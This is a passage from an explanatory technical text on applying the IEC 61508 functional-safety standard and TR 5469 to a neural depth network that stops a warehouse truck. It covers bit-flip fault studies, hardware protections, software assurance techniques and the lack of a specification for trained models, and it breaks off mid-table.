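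Suppose the network multiplies the weight of 0.2 by an activation of 0.5 and adds the product, 0.1, to many others. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of the weight changes the product to 0.10004, which will hardly affect any distance. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the product to 6,552, which is far larger than the rest of the sum.

Even this error may disappear. Many networks follow each layer with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the weight was −0.2, the huge negative sum becomes zero. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small area of the image, which removes many small errors but passes on a huge positive one. Some networks also have normalisation layers, which scale values by their neighbours and so shrink an outlier. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling masked 84% of faults before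 the last layer.

Faults near the end of a network have fewer layers left to mask them. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into language models and found that accuracy fell most when the faults were in the last three or four of about 30 blocks. They also found that errors become diluted in layers that increase the number of values and concentrated in layers that reduce it.

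A classifier has one more safeguard, because an error in its scores changes its answer only if a wrong class then scores higher than the right one. The depth network lacks this safeguard because it outputs the distance itself, so an error of ten centimetres is passed directly to the distance check. That error changes the decision only when someone is standing near the limit.

### Testing the claim of low vulnerability

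TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors. It cites a 2017 paper by Li and colleagues and a study of instructions in programs for graphics processors (GPUs).

Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers in six number formats. They flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each latch (a circuit that holds one bit) in the arithmetic units, and counted how often the network's top answer changed. For AlexNet, it changed in 0.38% of runs with 32-bit floating-point numbers and in 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that reserves 21 bits for the whole-number part. Reserving only five bits reduced the latter share about 240-fold, because a flipped bit could no longer produce a very large number.

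Later experiments on image networks also found mostly low shares. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collect results from several research groups, which range from about 0.1% to 1.6%. They conclude that these networks are naturally highly resilient, but in the same article they reject the older belief that networks largely tolerate soft errors, and stress that a single bit flip can cause a safety violation.

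The two statements are compatible because a small share of a large number of faults can still be too many. The 2017 paper calculates the failure rate of a chip as

rate = Σ (raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × share of faults that change the output)

with one term for each component. The unit is the FIT, or one failure per billion hours. Li and colleagues assume 20.49 FIT per megabit. The accelerator's main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits, so it suffers some 125 FIT of bit flips. For AlexNet, 0.16% of these change the answer, which gives 0.2 FIT. For ConvNet, a five-layer network that sorts images into ten classes, 69.7% do, which gives 87 FIT. The paper cites a limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip under ISO 26262, so an identical buffer would be acceptable with one network and far over the limit with the other.

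If every changed answer were dangerous, all four kinds of buffer together would add 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the truck with ConvNet, which is 80% of the stricter target of 2 × 10⁻⁷. With AlexNet they would add 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The raw rate is uncertain because Li and colleagues extrapolated it from a measurement on an older generation of chips, after correcting a mistake they had found in it. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) uses a more detailed calculation. It gives each storage element in the chip its own flip probability and its own chance of corrupting the output, then combines them on the assumption that flips are independent.

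Recent experiments cover transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three models that had 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and coding.

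These averages do not show which bit flips cause the damage. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi, one of the models, answered 84% of the questions in a reading test correctly. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points when Huang and colleagues flipped a random bit in an intermediate result while the model read the question, and by 21 points when they always flipped bit 14, the highest exponent bit. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in sixteen, and one sixteenth of 21 is 1.3, so this bit position can account for almost the entire average loss.

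Chai and colleagues' results look worse, but their method was different. They flipped bits in the registers of a GPU while it ran six smaller language models, with 4,000 runs per model. A single flip led to a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Crashes were common because many registers hold memory addresses rather than the network's numbers. Silent corruption again depended mainly on one bit, the highest exponent bit. Flipping it silently corrupted the output in about 24% of runs for two of the three model families, compared with under 1% for low-order bits.

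TR 5469 suggests simulating hardware faults by flipping bits in individual weights. This method cannot reproduce address errors, in which the chip reads or writes the wrong place in memory. Chai and colleagues examined 200 cases of silent corruption and found that 11% came from address errors.

Even number formats without an exponent have bits that are dangerous if flipped. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights, at a rate of three flips per 10,000 bits. The model's performance occasionally collapsed, and replaying the flips one at a time revealed single bits that could cause a collapse. A random sample of a few thousand faults can easily miss such a bit.

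TR 5469's claim is therefore fair for the average fault in a large image network. It does not justify skipping the calculation, because the result also depends on the amount of memory, the number format and the particular network.

### From injection results to the safe failure fraction

TR 5469 describes the share of faults that lead to safe behaviour as useful information for certain networks. A developer might want to use this share in the safe failure fraction (SFF), which limits the SIL that the developer can claim for the hardware.

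Suppose the depth network has 25 million parameters of 16 bits each, all in unprotected on-chip memory. At Li and colleagues' raw rate, this memory has about 8,000 FIT, or 80 flips per ten million hours, which happens to equal the total failure rate of all the other hardware in the earlier table for the truck. If 0.3% of flips change the output, and every such change makes the system miss a person, the flips add 0.24 dangerous undetected failures per ten million hours to the existing 5.

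If the developer counts the other 99.7% as safe failures, the SFF rises from 94% to 97%:

SFF = (75 + 79.76) / (80 + 80) = 97%

Adding a large unprotected memory would thus improve the SFF while making the truck slightly more dangerous. Part 4 of the 2010 standard prevents this by defining "no effect" failures as a separate category and excluding them from the SFF. Without the masked flips, the SFF falls slightly, from 93.8% to 93.5%. The injection result still counts towards the PFH, which rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.24 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

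However, the 0.3% figure is much less reliable than a relay's failure rate because it depends on what the developer counts as a harmful output. Li and colleagues tried four definitions: a changed top answer, a top answer from outside the original top five, and a change in confidence of more than 10% or 20%. The choice of definition hardly mattered for networks with 1,000 classes but mattered a great deal for ConvNet, which has ten. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) reports separate probabilities for a numerical offset alone and for a wrong classification. For language models, Chai and colleagues counted any changed word or word fragment as corruption, while Huang and colleagues counted only wrong final answers. The truck's developer would have to count missed stops, which none of these experiments measured.

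The effect of a fault also depends on the input. A bit flip that adds 30 centimetres to every distance has no effect in an empty aisle but prevents a stop when someone stands at 1.9 metres. A test that used only pictures of empty aisles would class the fault as masked. Chai and colleagues found large differences between tasks. As they increased the number of faults, one model's chance of a correct result on a language-modelling text fell from 68.6% to below 10%, while some models still solved a mathematics problem about 60% of the time after eight faults. They used only one sample from each data set, so some of the difference may come from the samples rather than the tasks.

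Faults in weights persist, so one fault can affect many images. Suppose a flipped bit in a weight causes a wrong output for one image in 1,000. An experiment that tests one image per fault will almost always record this fault as masked. But a truck that processes ten images a second processes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and the output would be wrong for about 288 of them. The developer therefore needs to know the share of faults that will cause a missed stop before the computer next checks or reloads its weights. That share can be far higher than the share that changes the output for a single image.

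### Protections and their cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two. It needs eight check bits for a 64-bit word, an overhead of 12.5%, but six for a 16-bit word, an overhead of 37.5%. Li and colleagues therefore consider the overhead high for the small buffers inside an accelerator, which the chip reads in short pieces. Huang and colleagues note that not all GPUs protect all their on-chip memory with error correction. Error-correcting memory is the obvious first step for the truck's 25 million parameters, since it would correct most of the 80 flips per ten million hours.

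It does not protect the arithmetic. Lockstep cores do, by running the same program on two processor cores and comparing their results at every step, which requires roughly twice the computing hardware. They cannot detect when a fault-free network misjudges an image, because both cores produce the same wrong result. Li and colleagues object that such comparisons also flag many faults that the network would have masked. That matters little for the truck. Even if it stopped for every one of the 80 flips, it would make one unnecessary stop in 25 years of running 5,000 hours a year. The extra chip area and power are more serious drawbacks.

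A chip designer can limit the added area by protecting only the sensitive bits. Tripling a latch takes 3.5 times the area and cuts its failure rate by a factor of a million, while a simpler design takes 15% more area and cuts the rate by a factor of 6.3. Li and colleagues calculated that using the strongest designs only for the most sensitive bits would reduce the failure rate a hundredfold with about 20% more latch area.

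Range limits are applied in software and work because the worst bit flips produce enormous numbers. In AlexNet, fault-free activations stay between about −692 and 663 in the first layer and between −6 and 16 in the last. Li and colleagues recorded such limits for each layer, widened them by 10%, and raised an alarm for any value outside them. This caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer. About 10% of all injected faults were harmless but set off the alarm. A later method, Ranger, forces values back into range instead of raising an alarm. Li and colleagues report in their 2025 article that Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient, with no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computing time.

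*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) uses range limits as the basis of a prototype safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its example is a network that classifies vehicles in traffic camera images. The limits come from sample images, so an unusual scene may exceed them without any fault. They also cannot catch a wrong value that stays within the normal range, which is why Li and colleagues left ConvNet and the narrower fixed-point formats out of their test.

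Checksums can catch smaller errors. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of activations A by a matrix of weights W to give Y. Adding up each column of A and multiplying the sums by W must give the same result as adding up each column of Y:

(1ᵀA)W = 1ᵀY

For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by W also gives 62 and 72. If a bit flip turns the 43 into 299, the first column of Y adds up to 318 instead of 62, and the check detects the error. With floating-point numbers, the check has to allow for rounding, so it misses the smallest errors. It also misses a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both calculations use that weight.

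Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the layers that do not expand the number of values, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work. This prevented between 80% and 90% of the accuracy loss. They estimated the extra computation by counting operations and did not measure running time. The 80% to 90% figure measures recovered accuracy, so it is not diagnostic coverage under IEC 61508, which is the share of dangerous failures that a check detects.

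Another way to detect faults is to compute a result twice on the same hardware. Huang and colleagues repeated only the computation of the first word fragment of each answer, which detected 82% of harmful faults and delayed that fragment by 3.4%. This approach can miss a stuck bit because the bit may corrupt both results in the same way.

Some protections reduce the network's accuracy when there is no fault. When Huang and colleagues switched the most sensitive layers of Phi to 8-bit integers, its accuracy on a science test rose from 81.8% to 83.0% with a fault but fell from 85.2% to 84.4% without one. Since a fault might occur once in many years, a similar trade-off in the truck would cause far more errors than it prevents.

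Fault-aware training simulates hardware errors during training so that the finished network depends less on any single value. TR 5469 recommends it where developers can predict the errors, because it makes the network more resilient only to specific kinds of fault. It requires no extra hardware, but it changes the network's parameters, so developers have to repeat both their fault-injection tests and their tests of how often the network misses people.

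## How systematic faults are controlled, and which measures still work for a trained model

Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit in the truck's computer, but if a programmer typed a limit of 1,000 millimetres instead of 2,000, it will preserve the wrong value. Hardware calculations do not include that mistake, and IEC 61508 gives software no failure rate. Part 3 of the standard instead prescribes how developers must specify, design, write, test and change software. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that systematic faults can enter at any stage of the lifecycle, and that disciplined work aims to keep their effect negligible compared with the SIL target.

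A record of past software failures would not give a useful failure rate either, because engineers fix the cause of each failure they find, and the record then describes a program that no longer exists. Instead, developers have to show how they worked, and an independent assessor checks the evidence.

### The V-model and traceability

The V-model arranges software development in a V shape. Down the left side, developers refine the safety requirements into an architecture, then into a design for each module, and finally into code at the bottom. Up the right side, they test the modules, then the modules together, then the complete software on its hardware. In each test, they check the result against the document at the same height on the left.

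For the truck, the software requirement might be to send a stop signal within 200 milliseconds when a person is closer than 2,000 millimetres. The architecture divides the work among modules that run the network, build the three-dimensional view, check the distances and drive the output. The design of the distance check states that distances arrive in whole millimetres, measured from the front bumper, and that an invalid value must also cause a stop. A programmer writes the comparison only after the requirement, architecture and design have been specified.

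A module test at 1,500 millimetres exposes the mistyped constant, because the design requires a stop command at that distance and the program doesn't send one. An integration test can expose a view module that measures distance from the camera, which is half a metre behind the bumper. Neither test would show that the 2,000-millimetre limit is too short. A loaded truck that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, plus the 0.4 metres it covers during the 200-millisecond delay, so it would hit a person first detected at the limit. Validation on a loaded truck can find this fault because it compares the truck's behaviour with the original purpose.

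Traceability links all these documents in both directions. A reviewer can start from the requirements and check that each one has a corresponding design, code and test. The reviewer can also start from the code and find parts that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover service mode that suppresses the stop signal during repairs.

Tracing stops at the depth network in both directions. A reviewer can link the stop requirement to the network as a whole, but not to any of its 25 million parameters, and no document lists everything that counts as a person. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training cannot serve as a verification step, because it fits the model to its training set by construction. A good fit to that set therefore shows only that training worked.

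### Graded techniques and independent assessors

Annex A of part 3 has ten tables of techniques, covering stages from the requirements specification to the final assessment. Nine more tables in Annex B break some of the techniques down further. Annex A is normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements, and Annex B is informative. Each technique has a grade for each SIL: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (–), or not recommended (NR). A developer who omits an HR technique or uses an NR technique has to explain why. Techniques with the same number but different letters, such as 3a to 3g, are alternatives, and the developer normally needs only one.

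The grades usually become stricter as the SIL rises. In the table on programming languages, for example, restricting programmers to a safer subset of the language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is HR at SIL 3 and 4. Some grades stay the same, such as that for using a strongly typed language, whose compiler rejects programs that mix up different kinds of data, which is HR at every level.

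Some manufacturers build such limits into their tools. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from ABB whose programming editor can stop a program from loading if it breaks a rule. ABB allows its text-based language for functions up to SIL 3, but without loops. A neural network's code consists almost entirely of loops that multiply and add.

The tables grade techniques without specifying how thoroughly to apply them. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for software assessors, takes up an informal scale from Annex C of part 3:

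| Rigour | Meaning | Example | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective acceptance criteria | Black-box tests based on judgement | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Tests with coverage metrics | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | SIL 4, where available |

The truck's protective stop needs SIL 2, for which this scale requires only the lowest rigour. A team could meet that requirement with field trials that the team itself considers sufficient. This is tolerable for a distance check of a few dozen lines, because reviewers can also read the code, but for the depth network the trials would be nearly all the evidence.

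The assessor's independence also depends on the SIL. At SIL 1, the assessor can be someone in the company who had no part in the work. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, depending on the application, and SIL 3 requires an independent department or organisation. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation, although the 61508 Association notes that a separately managed division of the same company may qualify. In Lundteigen's account of the process industry, assessors spot-check the main documents and spend one or two days on interviews. One item on their checklist is whether comments in the program explain its complex parts, but nobody can add such comments to a network's parameters.

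### Systematic capability

Software has no PFH, so suppliers need another way to state which safety functions it is suitable for. Systematic capability (SC) is a grade from 1 to 4 that expresses confidence that an element's systematic integrity meets the matching SIL when engineers use the element according to its safety manual. For example, an element with SC 2 is suitable for functions up to SIL 2. IEC (2010) requires developers to specify the SC of safety software.

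Every element the protective stop depends on needs at least SC 2. A relay with SC 3 cannot compensate for a program with SC 1. However, if a dangerous failure requires separate systematic faults in two sufficiently independent elements, each with SC 1, designers can claim SC 2 for the combination. The standard allows only one such increase, and it would be hard to show that two depth networks trained on the same images are sufficiently independent.

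A developer can earn a grade by following the prescribed measures or by showing that the element is proven in use. For existing software, a developer can also assemble the missing evidence afterwards. Proof from use suits a program that stays the same for years. Retraining changes the depth network's behaviour in ways that nobody can fully list in advance, so its service record has to start again. A new network's grade therefore depends on how many of the prescribed measures still work.

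### What the standard says about AI

The 2010 edition of part 3 mentions AI in its table on software architecture, Table A.2. Directly below the AI entry is a related one on dynamic reconfiguration. Both have the same grades:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

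Part 7 of the standard explains the entries. Its first edition (IEC, 2000) describes AI programs that forecast faults from trends, correct them and supervise maintenance, so that a system can react flexibly to possible hazards. Developers might derive the rules for such programs directly from the specifications and check the rules against them. The two references for this description date from 1986 and 1989, and one is a textbook on expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Dynamic reconfiguration moves the work of a failed unit to units that still function.

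The AI entry would apply to the truck if its left camera died and an AI program reconstructed the missing view from the other cameras while the truck was driving. The entry refers back to a warning in IEC 61508's description of error-correcting codes that a safety system should normally discard faulty data, because only some errors can be corrected properly. The truck can stop instead of relying on a reconstructed view.

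The depth network measures distances in a system with no fault to correct, and its parameters stay fixed while the truck drives. Braband and Schäbe (2020), who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the certification firm TÜV Rheinland, make this argument in general terms in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the entries concern reactions to a fault in the control system, and that such reactions would make the system unpredictable. They regard AI built into the control system from the start as one of its features.

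Others read the standard as restricting AI in general. Lundteigen tells students that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) write that current functional safety standards do not recommend AI, and cite Table A.2. They also believe that the standards forbid or strongly discourage software requirements that allow a probability of failure.

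Table A.2 does not support a ban. It has no recommendation against either technique at SIL 1, and at higher levels a developer can still use a technique marked NR (not recommended) if they justify it. The 61508 Association also accepts alternatives to the listed techniques if they fit the spirit of the standard and the assessor finds them appropriate. However, a truck that kept learning from its own journeys would count as using dynamic reconfiguration, because the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 treats learning by an individual robot as dynamic reconfiguration of its weights.

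Lundteigen bases her conclusion on better grounds than Table A.2, namely properties that Annex C of part 3 sets as goals for a software architecture. Training data specify a network only implicitly, so nobody can fully check that the specification is correct. A network is also hard to understand, reviewers cannot inspect it for design faults as they would inspect code, and it may behave unexpectedly after incomplete training. Annex C is informative, so these points are not a prohibition, but they explain why a developer who has dealt with the AI entry in Table A.2 still has most of the work ahead.

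### TR 5469's review of the techniques

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through all 19 tables and comments on nearly every technique. Most comments simply mark the technique as applicable to AI as well. A minority, including those on coding standards and static analysis, separate elements that do not depend on the application, such as the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic on a graphics processor, from elements that do, above all the trained model. For the truck, the main entries work out roughly as follows:

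| Measure | Code that runs the network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Works | Works if it includes the data |
| Interface and response-time tests | Work | Work |
| Black-box tests | Work | Work, but each test covers less |
| Impact analysis of changes | Works | Works only for the model as a whole |
| Coding standards, typed language | Work | Have almost nothing to act on |
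| Static analysis, structural coverage | Work | Reveal little about behaviour |
| Formal proof | Works for parts | Works for parts |

TR 5469 is more optimistic than this table in places, but its annex covers AI elements that developers can handle under existing standards. TR 5469 puts the truck's depth network in a different class, which needs additional methods, so a developer cannot assume the annex's measures are sufficient for the truck.

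### Measures that carry over

Configuration management records which version of everything went into a product. For the distance check, that means the source code, the compiler and its settings. For the depth network, it also means the images, the labels, the training program and the finished parameters. The parameters need their own record because, as Salay and colleagues warn, training can produce a different model even from the same training set. A team that kept only the images and the training program might never be able to rebuild the network it had tested.

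Interface tests check what passes between modules, so they apply however a module computes its output. The depth network must deliver an image of the right size, in the right units, before the deadline. If it does not, the next module must stop the truck. Timing may even be easier to guarantee than for conventional software. A typical depth network performs the same number of multiplications for an empty aisle as for a crowded one, while an ordinary program may take longer on complicated input.

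Black-box tests compare a program's output with the requirement, without using knowledge of the program's internal structure. IEC suggests dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, which are ranges that the program should treat alike, and testing values inside each range, at its limits and beyond them. For the distance check, a few values, such as 700, 1,999, 2,000 and 5,000 millimetres, are enough. Anyone who has read the program's single comparison knows that if it stops the truck at 700 millimetres, it will also do so at 900.

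The literature disagrees about whether this works for a trained model. TR 5469 lists equivalence classes as applicable, and Salay and colleagues count boundary values among the techniques that need no adaptation. Morikawa and Matsubara hold that traditional tests based on either cannot be applied. A tester can define a class such as "worker crouching within two metres" and run the tests, but the network may place one crouching worker correctly and misjudge another who wears a dark jacket, so a single pass is weak evidence about the rest of the class. Morikawa and Matsubara are therefore right insofar as a few tests per class are no longer sufficient. The tests remain useful, but the team needs many images for each class and has to treat the results as a sample.

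Changes are a similar case. Raising the limit in the distance check from 2,000 to 2,500 millimetres affects one comparison, and an engineer can list everything that depends on it. Retraining the network with 500 new pictures of crouching workers may alter all 25 million parameters. It may correct those cases but make the network worse at judging people who carry boxes. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. TR 5469 suggests planning for changes during development by writing down which events, such as an anomaly in operation, will trigger a change to the model and what the team will do in each case.

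### Measures that reach the code but not the model

Coding standards forbid constructions that often cause mistakes or make a program hard to check. For example, they limit pointers, which refer to places in memory, because a wrong pointer can overwrite unrelated data. These rules are useful for the library that multiplies the truck's matrices. But the model's parameters contain no pointers, jumps or variable names, so they would satisfy every such rule even if someone replaced them with random numbers.

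A limit on module size has the same weakness. IEC 61508 gives two to four screens as a typical maximum for a subprogram, so that people can understand it. The code for a network layer fits on one screen whether the layer has a hundred parameters or ten million. TR 5469 proposes counting nodes, connections or layers instead. This would measure the size of the network rather than its code, but a network small enough for a person to understand would hardly produce a usable depth image.

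Certified tools also cover only part of the work. TR 5469 contrasts TensorFlow, a general-purpose program for building and training models, with TensorRT, which converts the trained model into a form that the truck's computer can run, and which it describes as certified. IEC cautioned in 2000 that certificates for tools usually confirm that they follow a language or process standard, and say nothing about safety. A certified converter can reproduce a network's misjudgements exactly. The training program arguably deserves as much scrutiny as a compiler, since its output goes straight into the product. (The draft third edition of part 3, which IEC circulated in 2025, adds a normative annex on confidence in such offline tools.)

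Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, is the clearest example of a measure that can be satisfied while providing almost no information. Full branch coverage requires each "if" to come out both true and false at least once during testing. IEC 61508-3 recommends 100% branch coverage at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

The distance check has one important decision, whether the distance is below the limit. Full branch coverage requires one test with a person close by and one with nobody near. Branch coverage is a weak check even here, since tests at 500 and 3,000 millimetres would both pass with the mistyped limit of 1,000. But it forces the testers to try every rule the programmer wrote.

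In simplified form, the code for a typical layer of the depth network looks like this:

```
for each output:
    total = bias
    for each input:
        total = total + weight × input
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
```

The code branches only where a loop repeats or ends and where it checks whether a total is negative. A layer computes many thousands of totals for each image, and practically any image makes some negative and others positive, so a single photograph of an empty aisle achieves 100% branch coverage of this code. Many libraries avoid the branch on negative totals by using an instruction that picks the larger of two numbers.

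The result would also be the same for an untrained network with random parameters, because the code is identical. TR 5469 points out that deep networks typically have no branching statements, and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs is hard to achieve. Testers could treat each total as if it had its own "if" statement, and a few images might then cover both outcomes for most totals. But the network's behaviour depends on the combination of outcomes, and 1,000 totals have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations. No test campaign can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

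On the informal scale of rigour, tests with coverage metrics belong to R2, which should give high confidence. The network reached 100% coverage with a single photograph, so an assessor who accepted that figure would overestimate how rigorously the team had tested it.

Reviewers might instead use methods that explain a model's outputs. Morikawa and Matsubara judged four such methods to be only partial substitutes for requirements, consistency checks or white-box tests, which use knowledge of a program's internal structure.

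### Stateless design

Stateless software computes its output only from its current input, so the same input always gives the same output, which makes the software easier to test. It is the only technique that TR 5469's annex lists as "not appropriate" for AI elements, and the annex gives no reason.

The verdict makes sense for a system that keeps learning in use, or for a network that carries information from one video frame to the next. It does not obviously fit the truck, because a depth network that processes each image separately, with fixed parameters, is stateless in the ordinary sense. Either way, the rejection barely limits developers, because stateless design is one of seven lettered alternatives in its group, and TR 5469 treats the others, including independent monitors, as possible for AI.

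### An earlier count for cars

In 2017, Salay and colleagues asked similar questions about ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They counted 75 software techniques in its first edition, 34 of them for individual units of software. They sorted the 34 by whether each could apply to a machine learning component directly, after adaptation, or not at all.

About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all. The ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a trained model. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program step by step, would need adapting because nobody can follow a neural network in that way. Most of the directly applicable techniques were black-box methods. Fault injection also applied directly, since testers can change weights at random. The highly recommended techniques that applied directly were concentrated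 at the lower safety levels.

Salay and colleagues' result looks much worse for machine learning than TR 5469's annex, mainly because they assessed only the trained component, whereas TR 5469 often counts a technique as applicable if it works for the surrounding code. In both analyses, code-oriented rules fail for the model itself. Salay and colleagues attributed this partly to the rules' bias towards languages such as C, which also makes it hard to approve programs written in other well-established styles.

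One proposal is for the standard to state what each technique is for and accept any mature method that achieves the same purpose. The ban on reusing variable names, for instance, could become a requirement for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. This works well where a substitute exists. Branch coverage is meant to ensure that tests reach every kind of behaviour, and for the depth network a team could instead cover combinations of posture, lighting, clothing and distance. It is hard to show that this list of conditions is complete, because people have to think of the conditions in a warehouse, whereas a compiler can list every branch in a program.

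### Analysing how training can go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. A process FMEA does the same for the steps of a manufacturing or development process. TR 5469 recommends a process FMEA for training, to find and remove sources of bias and other limitations before the model is installed. It suggests looking at the data sets, the model, the learning process and the links between the machine learning work and the safety lifecycle. Guidewords like those used in a HAZOP can help the team think of possible failures.

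An invented analysis for the depth network might include these entries:

| Step | What can go wrong | Effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect images | Nobody crouches in any picture | Network misjudges crouching workers | Count images for each posture |
| Record distances | Scanner reading is 0.1 seconds older than the image | Labels are too long when the truck approaches someone | Synchronise clocks and check against a target at a known distance |
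| Divide the data | Frames from one drive enter both training and test sets | Test results look too good | Divide by warehouse or by day |
| Train | Average error hides rare large errors | Team approves a dangerous network | Report the worst errors for each posture |
| Convert the model | Rounding changes some distances | Truck behaves differently from the tested model | Repeat the tests on the truck's computer |
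| Install | Technician loads an old parameter file | A corrected fault returns | Check the version and a checksum at start-up |

The second entry would be hard to find by testing. If the truck approaches a person at 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds makes the recorded distance 15 centimetres too long. The network learns to overestimate distances in such scenes. If the team recorded its test images with the same equipment, the test labels contain the same error, so the network's answers will match them closely. An analyst who examines the recording step and asks what happens if the clocks disagree can find the problem before training starts.

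People can also introduce errors when they label images by hand. To catch such errors, TR 5469's example of a camera system for cars has two people independently label every image and a third relabel a random 10%. Disagreements show where the instructions are unclear, although all three can still share a misunderstanding.

A clock error in the labels is a clear example of a systematic cause, since only a change of process and retraining can remove it. But a process FMEA can find only causes that belong to some step in the process. Even if the clocks agree, the labels are right and the pictures include hundreds of crouching workers, the network may still misjudge the one in the dark jacket. That error is dangerous, even though nobody carried out any step wrongly.

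## What is missing when a model has no specification

IEC 61508 defines failure by reference to a requirement, so whether the depth network failed when it misjudged the worker in the dark jacket depends on what it was required to do. The truck as a whole is clearly required to stop if a person is within two metres, and if it drives on, the protective stop has failed. It is much harder to say what the network was required to do with the pixels it received.

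A programmer can write the two-metre limit as a single comparison because the distance check receives a distance. The network receives brightness values, and no list of pixel patterns covers every worker, since a leg may fill 4,000 pixels or 40 and may be blue, grey or nearly black. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the example of a system that has to detect all pedestrians on the road, and raises the question of how a developer could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

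A depth network avoids part of this problem because it measures the distance to everything and does not have to decide what a person is. Its developers could require every measured distance to be within ten centimetres of the true one. But this requirement does not specify how pixels relate to distances, and no network will meet it in every conceivable scene. The developers still have to decide which scenes it must cover, including which postures, clothes and lighting.

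An error can exist without a specification, because its definition also allows a comparison with the true value. If a worker crouches 1.5 metres away and the network outputs 3.5 metres, that is an error of two metres, even if no document mentions crouching or dark jackets. Engineers can measure such errors with a laser scanner, but without a specification they cannot decide which errors are acceptable or trace an error back to an incorrect statement.

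### Data in place of requirements

Three choices in training take the place of a specification. The data determine which situations matter, the labels determine the right answer in each, and the loss function determines how much each wrong answer counts. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write that replacing detailed specifications with data sets makes machine learning both powerful and difficult to assure. People use machine learning for problems they cannot solve by writing rules.

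Suppose the truck's training set has 200,000 images, of which 500 show crouching workers. An assessor looking for the requirement to measure crouching workers can examine those 500 images. If a photographer took them all in one aisle on one afternoon, they fit the rule "measure crouching workers correctly", but they also fit "measure low shapes correctly in aisle 7", which nobody intended. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warn of this mismatch between the designer's objectives and what the model learned in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*.

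Tracing stops at the network for the same reason. No single statement covers dark jackets, because the information is spread across all the images.

Testing on held-out images gives only a limited guarantee. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. The warehouse can use a good score to estimate how often the network will be right on similar images overall, but not how often it will be right about crouching workers.

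### Problems that follow for verification

TR 5469 lists five problems for verification, and the missing specification is the first. Another is that developers cannot separate one behaviour of a model from the rest. In conventional safety software, each risk from the hazard analysis has its own countermeasure, and designers try to keep these from interfering with each other. The truck's speed limit and its distance check are separate pieces of code, so a tester can examine one without the other.

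In a network, the countermeasure may be a batch of training images, and all images adjust the same parameters. In an invented example, a network misjudges 20 of 1,000 crouching workers and 2 of 1,000 workers on ladders. After the team adds 2,000 images of crouching workers and retrains the network, it misjudges 3 crouching workers and 9 on ladders. The total number of errors has fallen from 22 to 12, but the risk to people on ladders has more than quadrupled.

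Limited test coverage has a similar origin. Since covering a network's code reveals almost nothing about its behaviour, testers have to cover the possible situations instead, and their number grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car as their example and list six features that could affect it:

| Feature | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Rain | 4 |
| Fog | 4 |
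| Angle of glare | 4 |
| Ambient light | 3 |
| How much of the sign is hidden | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | 3 |

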